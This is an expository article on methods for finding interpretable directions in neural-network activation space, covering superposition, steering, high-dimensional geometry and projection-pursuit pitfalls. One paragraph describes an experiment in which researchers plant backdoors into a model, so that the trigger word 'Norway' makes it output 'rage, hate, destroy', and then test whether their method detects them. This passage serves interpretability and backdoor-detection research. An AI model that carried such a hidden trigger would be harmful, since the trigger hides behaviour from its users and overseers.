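# Searching for interpretable directions in neural network activation space

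## Activations, directions and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Training adjusts the weights that determine these numbers until the outputs are good, so a network can recognise a dog even though its builders can't point to where it does so. Interpretability research tries to explain what the numbers computed between input and output represent. A large branch of this research assumes that each concept a network works with corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal states. Much of that work tries to find these directions without starting from a list of concepts.

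### From neurons to directions

Each number in a layer's list is the output of one unit, or neuron. The whole list for one input is an activation vector. A layer's activation vectors lie in a vector space called its activation space. The dimension of this space, d, is the length of the list, often several thousand in a language model.

Three neurons are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that an input produces the activation vector a = (3, 0, 6). A direction is a vector of length 1, for instance u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), whose squared entries add up to 1. To project a on u, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

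(3 × 2/3) + (0 × 2/3) + (6 × 1/3) = 4.

A second input with the activation vector (0, 6, 0) also has projection 4, although it shares no active neuron with the first. This can happen because a projection reduces an activation to one number. Each neuron is also a direction. The first neuron is (1, 0, 0), and the projection of a on it is 3. Multiplying and adding the entries of two directions in the same way gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

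Neurons are the obvious directions to try first. Neuroscientists studied the brain neuron by neuron for about a century, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues recount in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Some artificial neurons can be understood this way, such as those that respond to curves in an image and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable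 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers suppose the network represents, so it is always a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, have two causes. The first is harmless and occurs when features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "the text is in French" along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "the text mentions a dog" along (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but each feature affects both neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rotation to show that polysemantic neurons can be a product of the coordinate system. The second cause is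 crowding, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must serve several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that crowding implies polysemantic neurons, but that they can also occur without it.

How much the neuron axes matter depends on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes privileged if something in the network sets them apart. This is typically a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training may then favour features that line up with the axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which its layers add their results, has no such function. If one rotated it and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network would produce the same outputs.

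A small set of neurons can still account for a behaviour, even if the individual neurons are hard to describe briefly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units responsible for subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely when the researchers held all the others at their average values. They measured each neuron directly after its nonlinear function, where the axes are privileged. When they repeated the analysis one matrix multiplication later, they needed about a hundred times as many units.

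Researchers turned from single neurons to directions because a weighted sum of neurons can respond to one thing even when each neuron in it responds to several. Finding a direction for a known concept is easy. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected images of striped things and random images, trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets' activations apart, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction for "striped". Finding directions without labelled examples is much harder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, attempted this on a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a list of directions. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports more than 4,000 directions for a layer of 512 neurons.

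### Two hypotheses about how many there are

A result of that size, eight times as many directions as neurons, makes sense only under two assumptions, which are easily run together.

The linear representation hypothesis concerns the format in which a layer holds features. Write zᵢ(x) for the value of feature i on input x, and wᵢ for the direction that belongs to it. With M features, the activation vector is

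a(x) = z₁(x)w₁ + z₂(x)w₂ + … + z_M(x)w_M.

Only the step from feature values to activations needs to be linear. The value of a feature, such as whether a text is sarcastic, can be an arbitrarily complex function of the words in the text.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature the network uses is represented linearly, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples contradict the strong version. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and recurrent networks have encoded a token's position in nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failed test may only mean that the researcher chose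 the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

The hypothesis does not specify M, the number of directions. M could be smaller than d, with all the wᵢ at right angles, and the only difficulty would then be choosing the right axes. Curved features also complicate the count. A circle that represents the day of the week, for example, takes up two dimensions, and neither dimension alone represents the day.

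Under the superposition hypothesis, M is also larger than d. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the wᵢ must overlap. Elhage and colleagues observed this in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the projection onto each neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together and a ReLU can cut off small values.

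Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most k of M features are active at once, a width d of order k² log M is enough to recover every feature's value, to a fixed tolerance, with one linear projection per feature. This requirement is close to tight. With nonlinear recovery, the width can drop to order k log(M/k). In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width for a fixed k, so the theory sets no useful limit on how many directions a search should return. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat the true number of features as unknown and probably very large.

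### Reading and writing

Overlap has a further consequence. The direction along which an activation moves when a feature's value rises, the writing direction, need not be the best direction on which to project in order to recover that value, the reading direction. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, give an example with two neurons. Let

a = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1),

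where y is the value of the feature and e is a distractor, some unrelated quantity that also moves the activation. The writing direction is (1, 0). Take y = 0.5 and e = 2, so that a = (2.5, 2). Projecting on (1, 0) gives 2.5, which is mostly distractor. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, exactly y, whatever the value of e. Scaled to length 1, the reading direction is (0.71, −0.71), and it lies 45 degrees away from the writing direction.

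The second neuron in this example contains no information about y, yet its weight in the reading vector is as large as the first neuron's, because it is used to cancel the distractor. If the distractor's direction changes, the reading direction must change too, even though the network still writes the feature along (1, 0). *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where a decoder can put a large weight on a location that carries no signal, because that location shares noise with others that do.

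Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying a reading vector by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the writing direction, up to scale. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates this result. In the example, with y and e uncorrelated, multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, −1) cancels the distractor's part and leaves a multiple of (1, 0).

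Confusing reading and writing directions can spoil an experiment. Kim and colleagues' classifier returns a reading direction. Adding (1, −1) to the activation above would raise y by 2 but also lower e by 1, so an experimenter who edits along a reading direction also changes the distractor. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's reading and writing directions are almost perpendicular, while the writing directions of different features nearly coincide. They also show that this cannot happen if all the reading and writing vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate. A dictionary, meaning a list of directions used to rebuild activations, consists of writing directions.

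### What calling a direction interpretable means

In practice, a direction counts as interpretable once someone has described it and the description has passed a check. The usual first step is to run a large body of text through the network, project every activation on the direction, and give the inputs with the highest projections to a person or a language model to find a common theme. This method ignores nearly the whole range of the projection, and its results depend on the text. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten top sentences for neurons in the language model BERT from four datasets and found that the same neuron suggested different patterns in different datasets. Random directions can also look meaningful by this test.

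A stricter procedure tests the description on inputs that were not used to write it. A person or model who sees only the description predicts where the activation will be high, and the score measures how closely these predictions match the measured values. Work on individual neurons has also used this procedure; *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Tigges and colleagues for concise descriptions that predict strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Predicting strong activations well does not establish what weaker ones mean. A more serious limitation is that the score compares the description with activations inside one layer, and Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even when a description fits it well.

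Steering directly tests whether the network uses a direction. The experimenter replaces the activation a with a + cu, where u is the direction and c sets the strength, then lets the network continue and examines the output. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge blind to the condition compares the steered text with the unsteered one and rates movement towards the concept (C) and remaining coherence (H), both from 0 to 100. The score is C × (0.7 + 0.3 × H/100), so a text that has lost all coherence still keeps 70 per cent of its concept rating. Each direction keeps its best score over several strengths.

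Pushing an activation hard in any direction, even a random one, may change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the chosen direction moved the outcome about 24 points up or 18 points down relative to the random one, but one random direction is little evidence of how random directions behave in general. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used 50 random directions at its main setting. A label based on a feature's top inputs may describe "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", as that paper's title puts it.

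A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. The direction may have little effect because nothing downstream reads it in that setting. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that writing a direction into a transformer at layer eight raised an unrelated target word by a factor of only 1.1, but by a factor of 3.5 when a unit was added at layer ten to read that direction. Alternatively, the feature may have more than one dimension. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes a video model that encodes the direction of motion on a ring, where steering worked only when the experimenters moved dozens of perpendicular dimensions together.

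A direction that passes all these tests may still not be the exact direction the network writes along. A direction 20 degrees off still has a cosine of 0.94 with the true one, and will often have much the same top inputs and steering effect.

### Search as three choices

Any search for directions consists of a set of candidates, a score that ranks them, and an optimiser that looks for a candidate with a high score. The table sets out four familiar methods in these terms. Principal component analysis, the oldest, finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

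| Method | Candidates | Score | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting neurons | The d neuron axes | Fit of a description to new inputs | Try them all |
| Concept vector (Kim and colleagues) | All directions | Separation of labelled examples | Training of a linear classifier |
| Principal component analysis | Sets of perpendicular directions | Variance along them | Exact matrix computation |
| Sparse dictionary | Lists of K directions, with few in use per activation | Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | Usually gradient descent from random starting values |

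In the last row, a candidate is a whole list of directions, so the merit of one direction depends on the others in the list. The score also doesn't measure whether the directions mean anything to humans. Peng and colleagues define their score as the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, and people or language models examine the directions only afterwards.

The choice of candidates, score or optimiser can each go wrong separately. If the candidates are single directions, the search cannot return a circle as one object, whatever the score or optimiser. If the score rewards something other than what the network represents, a better optimiser only finds the wrong answer more reliably. The optimiser may also stop short of the best candidate. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues allows for this by assuming only a dictionary whose error is within a constant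 factor of the lowest possible. If several dictionaries come that close, the random starting values can determine which one a run returns.

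## Why directions cannot be checked one by one

An optimiser can stop short of the best candidate, so a researcher might want to search without one. Someone who inspects neurons can check them all. The equivalent for directions would be to apply the checks described above to every unit vector in activation space and keep those that pass.

A search that checks candidate directions one by one, whether in order or at random, will never finish in practice if three premises hold. First, the directions a network uses, together with everything close to them, make up a tiny part of all directions. Second, the search can detect one of these directions only by checking a candidate close to it. Third, every check takes computation.

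Statisticians met this problem in much smaller spaces. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, had in mind tables with four to ten variables and rarely more than twenty. They note that with two variables one can look at practically every projection, but that this becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Simpson, Tabatsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the curse from high-dimensional data*, put the number of projections onto N dimensions at about d^N/N! and regard computing time as the main obstacle. For planes in a 768-dimensional space, that formula gives about 295,000, which is roughly the number of ways to pick two of the original axes. A computer could check that many, but they leave out every direction between the axes. In a transformer's residual stream, the axes have no special status, so a feature could lie along any of those directions.

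### How small the target is

In a space of many dimensions, a random unit vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given target direction. The cosine between the two averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, that is about 0.036.

The vectors whose cosine with the target is at least t form a cap on the sphere, centred on the target. The chance that a random vector lands in the cap is the cap's share of the surface:

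P(cosine ≥ t) ≈ (1 − t²)^((d − 1)/2) / (t√(2πd)).

The numerator has the most effect on the formula's value. The rim of the cap has radius √(1 − t²), and the surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions. Shrinking a region by some factor in each of d − 1 dimensions multiplies its size by that factor to the power d − 1. The denominator corrects for the cap's shape. *Minimal dispersion on the sphere* (Litvak, Sonnleitner and Szczepanski, 2025) collects bounds that put the true share between about a third of the formula's value and the full value, as long as t is at least 1/√d.

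For d = 768 and t = 0.7, the numerator is 0.51 to the power 383.5, or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹³. The denominator is 0.7 × 69.5 ≈ 48.6. The chance is therefore about 10⁻¹¹⁴, compared with 0.15 in three dimensions. The table gives other values, all but the first rounded to the nearest power of ten. It also has a column for d = 5,120, the width of the language model Qwen3.6-27B.

| Cosine at least | Angle at most | Chance for d = 768 | Chance for d = 5,120 |
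|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.003 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.3 | 73° | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰⁷ |
| 0.5 | 60° | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 10⁻³²² |
| 0.7 | 46° | 10⁻¹¹⁴ | 10⁻⁷⁵¹ |

A network may use many directions, and finding any one of them could count as success, but this helps very little. Even with a trillion such directions, the chance of a hit at d = 768 and t = 0.7 rises to at most 10⁻¹⁰².

A systematic grid does no better than random draws. A grid is sure to come within cosine 0.7 of every possible target only if the caps around its points cover the whole sphere. This takes at least as many points as the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap, which is again around 10¹¹⁴. The results of Litvak and colleagues imply that the best arrangement needs at most about 10,000 times that number.

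### How many directions are clearly different

Many of these candidates are not near-duplicates of one another, which makes the search harder. A second calculation shows how many. Two directions are nearly orthogonal if their cosine lies between −e and e, for some small e.

Start with a single random pair. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) quotes a bound from Ball, by which the cap of vectors with cosine above e takes up at most exp(−de²/2) of the sphere. Adding the opposite cap, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than e is at most 2 exp(−de²/2). Now draw N directions. They form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is less than

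N² exp(−de²/2).

This number is below 1 when N is at most exp(de²/4). Some draws must then contain no overlapping pair, so at least exp(de²/4) nearly orthogonal directions fit in the space. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives the same exponential rate.

Take d = 2304, which lies between the widths of GPT-2 XL and the smallest LLaMA model, and e = 0.2, so that any two directions are at least 78 degrees apart. The exponent is 2304 × 0.04/4 = 23.04, which gives about 10¹⁰ directions. Choosing them one at a time, each outside the caps around those already chosen, gives more. Kainen and Kůrková proved that at least exp(de²/2) fit, or about 10²⁰ here. Elhage and colleagues cite this exponential growth as one reason to think superposition is plausible.

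The formula gives a lower bound, which is weak at small widths. For d = 768 and e = 0.1, it guarantees only about 7 directions, although 768 can fit at exact right angles to each other. Luisto (2025) warns in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that standard results of this kind give little information below several thousand dimensions.

A large computing cluster could check ten billion directions, but a list of ten billion well-separated directions may contain nothing close to the one a network uses, because nearly every other direction is far from all of them. If the list is random, its closest member to a given target in 2304 dimensions will have a cosine of only about 0.13 with that target.

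Such a list could still rebuild activations, which is a reason not to treat rebuilding alone as proof that a search has found interpretable directions. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), approximating a vector from random directions takes exponentially many of them if the coefficients must stay moderate. With arbitrarily large coefficients, fewer than d directions are enough, but the calculation becomes unstable.

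### Whether activations fill the space

Both calculations assume that the network can use every dimension. If the activations lay in a small subspace, the search could be limited to that subspace, and a random direction would be much more likely to fall close to the target. In 20 dimensions, a random direction reaches a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a target about once in 5,000 tries, so random search would work. In 100 dimensions the chance is about 10⁻¹⁶, and in 300 it is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

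The number of dimensions that activations fill depends on how it is measured. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the principal components needed to capture a given share of the variance. In the middle layers of some models, one or two components capture 50 to 90 per cent of it. In these models, a few entries of the activation vector grow very large, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest entries in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, and models like it need hundreds of components at every depth.

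The low counts are less helpful than they look, because if a few very large entries account for most of the variance, the features may well lie in the rest. Jones and Sibson made the same criticism of principal component analysis, which relies on large variation also being interesting.

Another measure, intrinsic dimension, can be estimated from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of dimensions needed to describe the data with minimal loss of information. One estimator divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. The median ratio is 1.41 in a plane but only 1.04 on a 20-dimensional surface, because in high dimensions many neighbours lie at almost the same distance.

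*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) applies this estimator to seven language models. The local dimension fell with depth in five of them while the effective rank rose. Effective rank measures how many directions the whole cloud of activations spreads over. The two can move in opposite directions because a thin sheet can bend through many dimensions, just as a coiled wire takes up three although it is locally a line. A search for straight directions has to cover the spread of the whole cloud, so a low local dimension does little to shrink the search. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that layers with lower intrinsic dimension tended to keep different inputs further apart, so a low value does not mean that the network has merged its inputs.

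Activations are spread unevenly over the sphere, so a researcher could use them as candidates instead of drawing directions evenly. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between pairs of token embeddings in GPT-2 small, where random directions would average 0. However, each activation mixes several features. If 64 perpendicular features contribute equally, the activation's cosine with each of them is 1/√64, or 0.125. In 5,120 dimensions, that is about nine times the typical magnitude for a random direction, but the activation is still 83 degrees from each feature.

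### What a check costs

Most checks begin with texts that strongly activate the direction, usually found by running the network over a corpus. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, instead trained a language model to write such texts on demand. They call this model a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM).

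The MAEM began as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, while the original stayed frozen as the network under study. A researcher scales a direction to match the copy's activation at a placeholder in the prompt and adds it there. The copy then generates a short text, which the original processes. The score is the highest cosine similarity, over all tokens, between the direction and the original's activation at layer 42.

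The copy first learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a matching text. Half of the directions were activations from web text, and half came from a sparse autoencoder. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the copy for raising the cosine, a reward that requires no labels.

On 486 activations held out from training, with the average activation subtracted, a single text reached a mean cosine of 0.76 and the best of 64 reached 0.85. The best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.57, and each doubling of the corpus added only about 0.025. Writing 64 texts took 3.35 seconds on an H200 GPU. Two methods that search for a text by swapping tokens took 82 and 280 times as long. The corpus scan took 6.3 seconds per direction, but only because one scan covered 512 directions.

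The texts were also informative. The researchers built steering vectors for 334 known concepts. For each vector, they gave a judge model eight texts and asked it to pick the right concept from ten. It picked correctly for 96 per cent of the vectors with the MAEM's texts and for 61 per cent with passages from the corpus.

Results were weaker for rare and narrow directions, which are the ones researchers would most like to check. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 directions from a sparse autoencoder that the MAEM had not seen. At least one of eight texts activated the direction in 89 per cent of cases overall, but in 62 per cent of cases for the quarter of directions that were active least often. In a finer dictionary of two million directions, the share was 18 per cent for the rarest quarter tested. The texts also resembled one another. Descriptions based on them picked out 38 per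 cent of other passages that activated the direction, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on corpus passages.

The MAEM reduces the compute needed to check a direction, but not the number of directions a random search would have to check. At 3.35 seconds per check, 10,000 GPUs could check about 10¹¹ directions in a year. In 5,120 dimensions, a random search would need about 10⁷⁵¹ attempts to find a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a given target. Making each check a thousand times faster would only reduce the shortfall from a factor of 10⁷⁴⁰ to 10⁷³⁷. The MAEM also has to be given a direction to check, and half of the directions it was trained on came from a dictionary that another method had already found.

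The MAEM's texts for 512 random directions reached an average cosine of only 0.05, which fits the premise that most of the sphere is empty. But a meaningful direction can also have a low cosine. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned small backdoors into the network, each of which writes along a known direction when a trigger word appears. After "Norway", for example, the network produces "rage, hate, destroy". The MAEM's texts for these directions had cosines of about 0.07, no better than chance. Yet 85 per cent of them contained one of the planted words, counting whichever sign of the direction worked better, while none of the texts for random directions did. Filtering candidates by cosine alone would have discarded the backdoor directions.

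### Searching without enumerating

The argument from size applies to methods that try candidates separately, which gradient methods don't do. They start from one direction, work out how a small change to each of its d entries would affect the score, and take a step to raise the score. The compute they need depends on the number of steps, not on the area of the sphere.

Suppose that activations in 768 dimensions have variance 100 along a target direction and variance 1 along every direction perpendicular to it, and that a search starts from a random direction whose cosine with the target is 0.036. The gradient of the variance is proportional to the covariance matrix times the current direction, so moving to the gradient's direction multiplies the part along the target by 100 and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The part along the target grows from 0.036 to 3.6 while the perpendicular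 part stays at 0.999, so the cosine rises to 0.96. A second step takes it above 0.9999. Drawing directions at random would take about 10¹¹⁴ attempts to reach a cosine of 0.7.

This works because the score slopes towards the target even from almost 90 degrees away, so the search doesn't have to start close to it by luck. Jones and Sibson therefore ask for a score that is continuous and, for gradient methods, continuously differentiable. A person's judgment of whether a direction is meaningful has neither property. A person shown the top texts for a random direction will usually find no common theme, and will still find none after any small change to the direction, so the search has no slope to follow. A language model can judge directions faster than a person, but its yes-or-no verdicts don't provide a slope either.

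Researchers therefore optimise a quantity with a smooth formula, such as the variance of the projections, their departure from a bell curve, or the reconstruction error. But these quantities can also be optimal at directions that mean nothing.

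## Why optimising a score finds patterns that mean nothing

Projection pursuit is the statistical term for searching for a direction with a high score. Friedman and Tukey proposed it in 1974 for exploring tables with many variables. The score, called a projection index, measures how interesting the data look when projected onto a direction. Many indices measure how far the projected values depart from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Clusters, long tails and sharp edges raise such an index.

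Any finite sample contains chance patterns as well as real ones, and the score is computed the same way for both. How often the highest-scoring direction reflects a chance pattern depends mainly on the number of data points per dimension.

### Most projections look Gaussian

The preference for non-Gaussian projections has a theorem behind it, which Diaconis and Freedman published in 1984. Under weak conditions, nearly every projection of a high-dimensional data set looks Gaussian, whatever the shape of the data. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Let X and X′ be two independent data points in d dimensions. As d grows, projections on random directions approach the standard bell curve exactly when

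‖X‖²/d → 1 and X·X′/d → 0.

The first condition means that all points lie about equally far from the origin. The projection of a single point on a random direction follows a bell curve with variance ‖X‖²/d, so every point has about the same curve. The second condition means that two points are nearly perpendicular, so their projections are nearly independent. A whole data set projected on one random direction therefore looks like independent draws from one bell curve.

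Language-model activations can violate the second condition. In models where one or two principal components capture more than half of the variance, two activations are often far from perpendicular, and the distribution of a random projection partly reflects the distribution along those components. Whitening, which subtracts the average activation and rescales every component to the same variance, fixes this.

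A projection that isn't a bell curve may not reveal anything about the source of the data if an optimiser found it. The theorem that most projections are bell curves concerns directions drawn at random, whereas an optimiser picks its direction after seeing the data. Dümbgen and Zerial compare the projected sample with the projection of the full distribution. For a direction fixed beforehand, the expected gap between the two is at most C/√n for n samples and some constant C, whatever the dimension d. For the direction with the largest gap, the bound is C√(d/n), which is about 28 times as large in 768 dimensions. A search for unusual projections tends to select directions with large gaps.

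### What a search finds in pure noise

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied how far projections of pure noise can depart from a Gaussian shape. Their data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so any other shape in a projected sample is an accident. The result depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples, d/n, as both grow. If the ratio goes to infinity, then for any distribution, some projection of the sample will match it. If the ratio converges to a finite value above zero, projections can't match some distributions but can still match various non-Gaussian ones. All projections look Gaussian only if the ratio falls to zero. For the middle case, Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, established bounds on how far from Gaussian a projection can be.

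This happens because a direction in d dimensions has d adjustable entries, and each sample adds one linear equation for its projected value. When there are at least as many entries as independent samples, the equations have a solution for any projected values we choose. Scaling that solution to length 1 changes the spread of the projected values but keeps the shape of their distribution. Matching the spread as well requires many more dimensions than samples, as in the first case of Bickel and colleagues.

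They also found that if the search is limited to directions that combine only a few of the d variables, all projections of noise look Gaussian again. In a neural network, these would be directions that involve only a few neurons. Dictionary learning uses a different kind of sparsity, which limits how many directions are combined to represent each activation but lets every direction involve all the neurons.

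Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, prove an exact failure for one common index, the excess kurtosis. For n projected values x₁, …, xₙ with average 0, it is

κ = (average of xᵢ⁴) / (average of xᵢ²)² − 3.

A bell curve has κ = 0. The lowest possible value is −2, which occurs when half the values are +c and half are −c. Two well-separated clusters of equal size come close to −2, so minimising kurtosis can find clusters without labels.

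In this model, the signal occupies r of the d dimensions and the other d − r contain only Gaussian noise. If the number of samples, n, is even and d − r is at least n − 1, some direction within the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. Its true excess kurtosis is 0, and it is at right angles to the direction the search should find. If r is at most n − 2, no direction within the signal reaches −2, so the meaningless direction has a better score than any direction within the signal.

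If we mark any half of n samples +1 and the other half −1, the marks add up to zero. Subtracting the average from the samples makes their projections on any direction add up to zero too, and n − 1 noise dimensions are enough to produce any list of n projections that add up to zero. Some noise direction therefore reproduces the marks exactly. With 700 samples in 768 dimensions, 8 of which carry signal, there are about 10²⁰⁹ ways to choose the halves, and each gives a noise direction with a perfect score.

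As the number of samples grows, noise stops producing a perfect score well before it stops scoring better than the true direction. The lowest kurtosis that Grozavescu and Girolami found in pure noise, with up to 252 dimensions and 25,600 samples, was roughly −6.36√(m/n), where m is the number of noise dimensions and n is the number of samples. The true direction in their main test problem has a kurtosis of −0.229, so by this formula noise gives a lower value until there are about 770 samples per noise dimension.

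The standard precaution is to search on one part of the data and check the best-scoring direction on the rest. Chance patterns don't recur in fresh data, so this check exposes a false direction, but it doesn't find the true one. In the experiments of Grozavescu and Girolami, the direction found by the unrestricted search had a kurtosis near 0 on held-out samples. With 800 validation samples, noise could make a false candidate score higher than the true direction. With 12,800, the true direction scored higher, but the search had never found it. Doubling the data changed the direction found by the unrestricted search very little.

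Searching only within the r signal dimensions worked. Grozavescu and Girolami can do this because they know the formula for how the signal enters their data. Nobody has such a formula for the features in a language model.

### Whether billions of activations are enough

A researcher can collect a billion activations from a language model, which makes the ratio of dimensions to samples almost zero. Bickel and colleagues found only bell curves in this case. Grozavescu and Girolami's formula puts the lowest kurtosis expected by chance at about −0.014 for a billion independent samples in 5,120 dimensions, though this extrapolates far beyond the range in which they measured it. Neighbouring tokens share their context, so a billion activations amount to fewer independent samples. Even so, if a search over such a corpus returns a direction with a kurtosis of −0.5, the value is so far below −0.014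 that chance is not a plausible explanation.

This defence covers scores that depend on the whole corpus, but it is much weaker for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens, a billion tokens contain 1,000 occurrences. These 1,000 activations contain nearly all the information about the concept's direction, and there are fewer of them than there are dimensions in the activation space.

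Even a researcher who knew where all the occurrences were would have trouble. Assume that the concept moves the activation by s along its direction and that everything else adds noise with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. Averaging n occurrences leaves noise of length about √(d/n), so the cosine between the average and the true direction is about

s / √(s² + d/n).

For s = 1 and d = 5,120, this is 0.40 with n = 1,000 occurrences and 0.98 with 100,000. A search without labels is harder because it must also find the occurrences.

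The sample is smaller still when a person or a language model judges a direction by reading its twenty top texts. A larger corpus changes which texts the judge sees, but not how many. The judge can also propose any theme after reading them, much as the optimiser can select any direction based on the data.

Even with a large sample, a search can find real structure that is irrelevant to its purpose. A corpus divides into clusters by language, source and formatting. A direction that separates program code from prose, for example, may be strongly non-Gaussian and reproducible but no help to someone looking for a different concept.

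### Random directions that look meaningful

The examples that most strongly activate a direction are weak evidence that it means something. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single units in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. They did the same for random directions. Both sets of images looked coherent. One random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Their evidence was rows of images for readers to inspect, with no blind ratings and no rows of randomly chosen images, so it doesn't show how much of the coherence viewers read into the images.

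Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added both controls in their study of a language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences contained a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random draws.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
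|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest projection on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Readers usually found a common theme in the top sentences for a random direction. The samples are too small to separate 80 from 82 per cent, but the gap to 14 per cent is large, so the readers were not simply inventing patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's activations, in which sentences with similar content lie close together. The far end of almost any direction therefore falls in a cluster of similar sentences, even if the direction as a whole encodes nothing.

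Outliers add to the effect. In a dataset of Quora questions, the most distant 1 per cent of sentences filled 48 per cent of all top places, although the illusion persisted without these sentences. Annotators also had different thresholds, with the most cautious finding about 0.6 patterns per set and the most generous 1.6.

If four in five random directions pass the judge's test, passing it is weak evidence that a direction found by optimisation is meaningful.

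An experiment on AlexNet seems to contradict both studies. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, materials, colours and other concepts. For each unit, they took the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations over all image positions and compared the regions where these occurred with the marked ones. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area.

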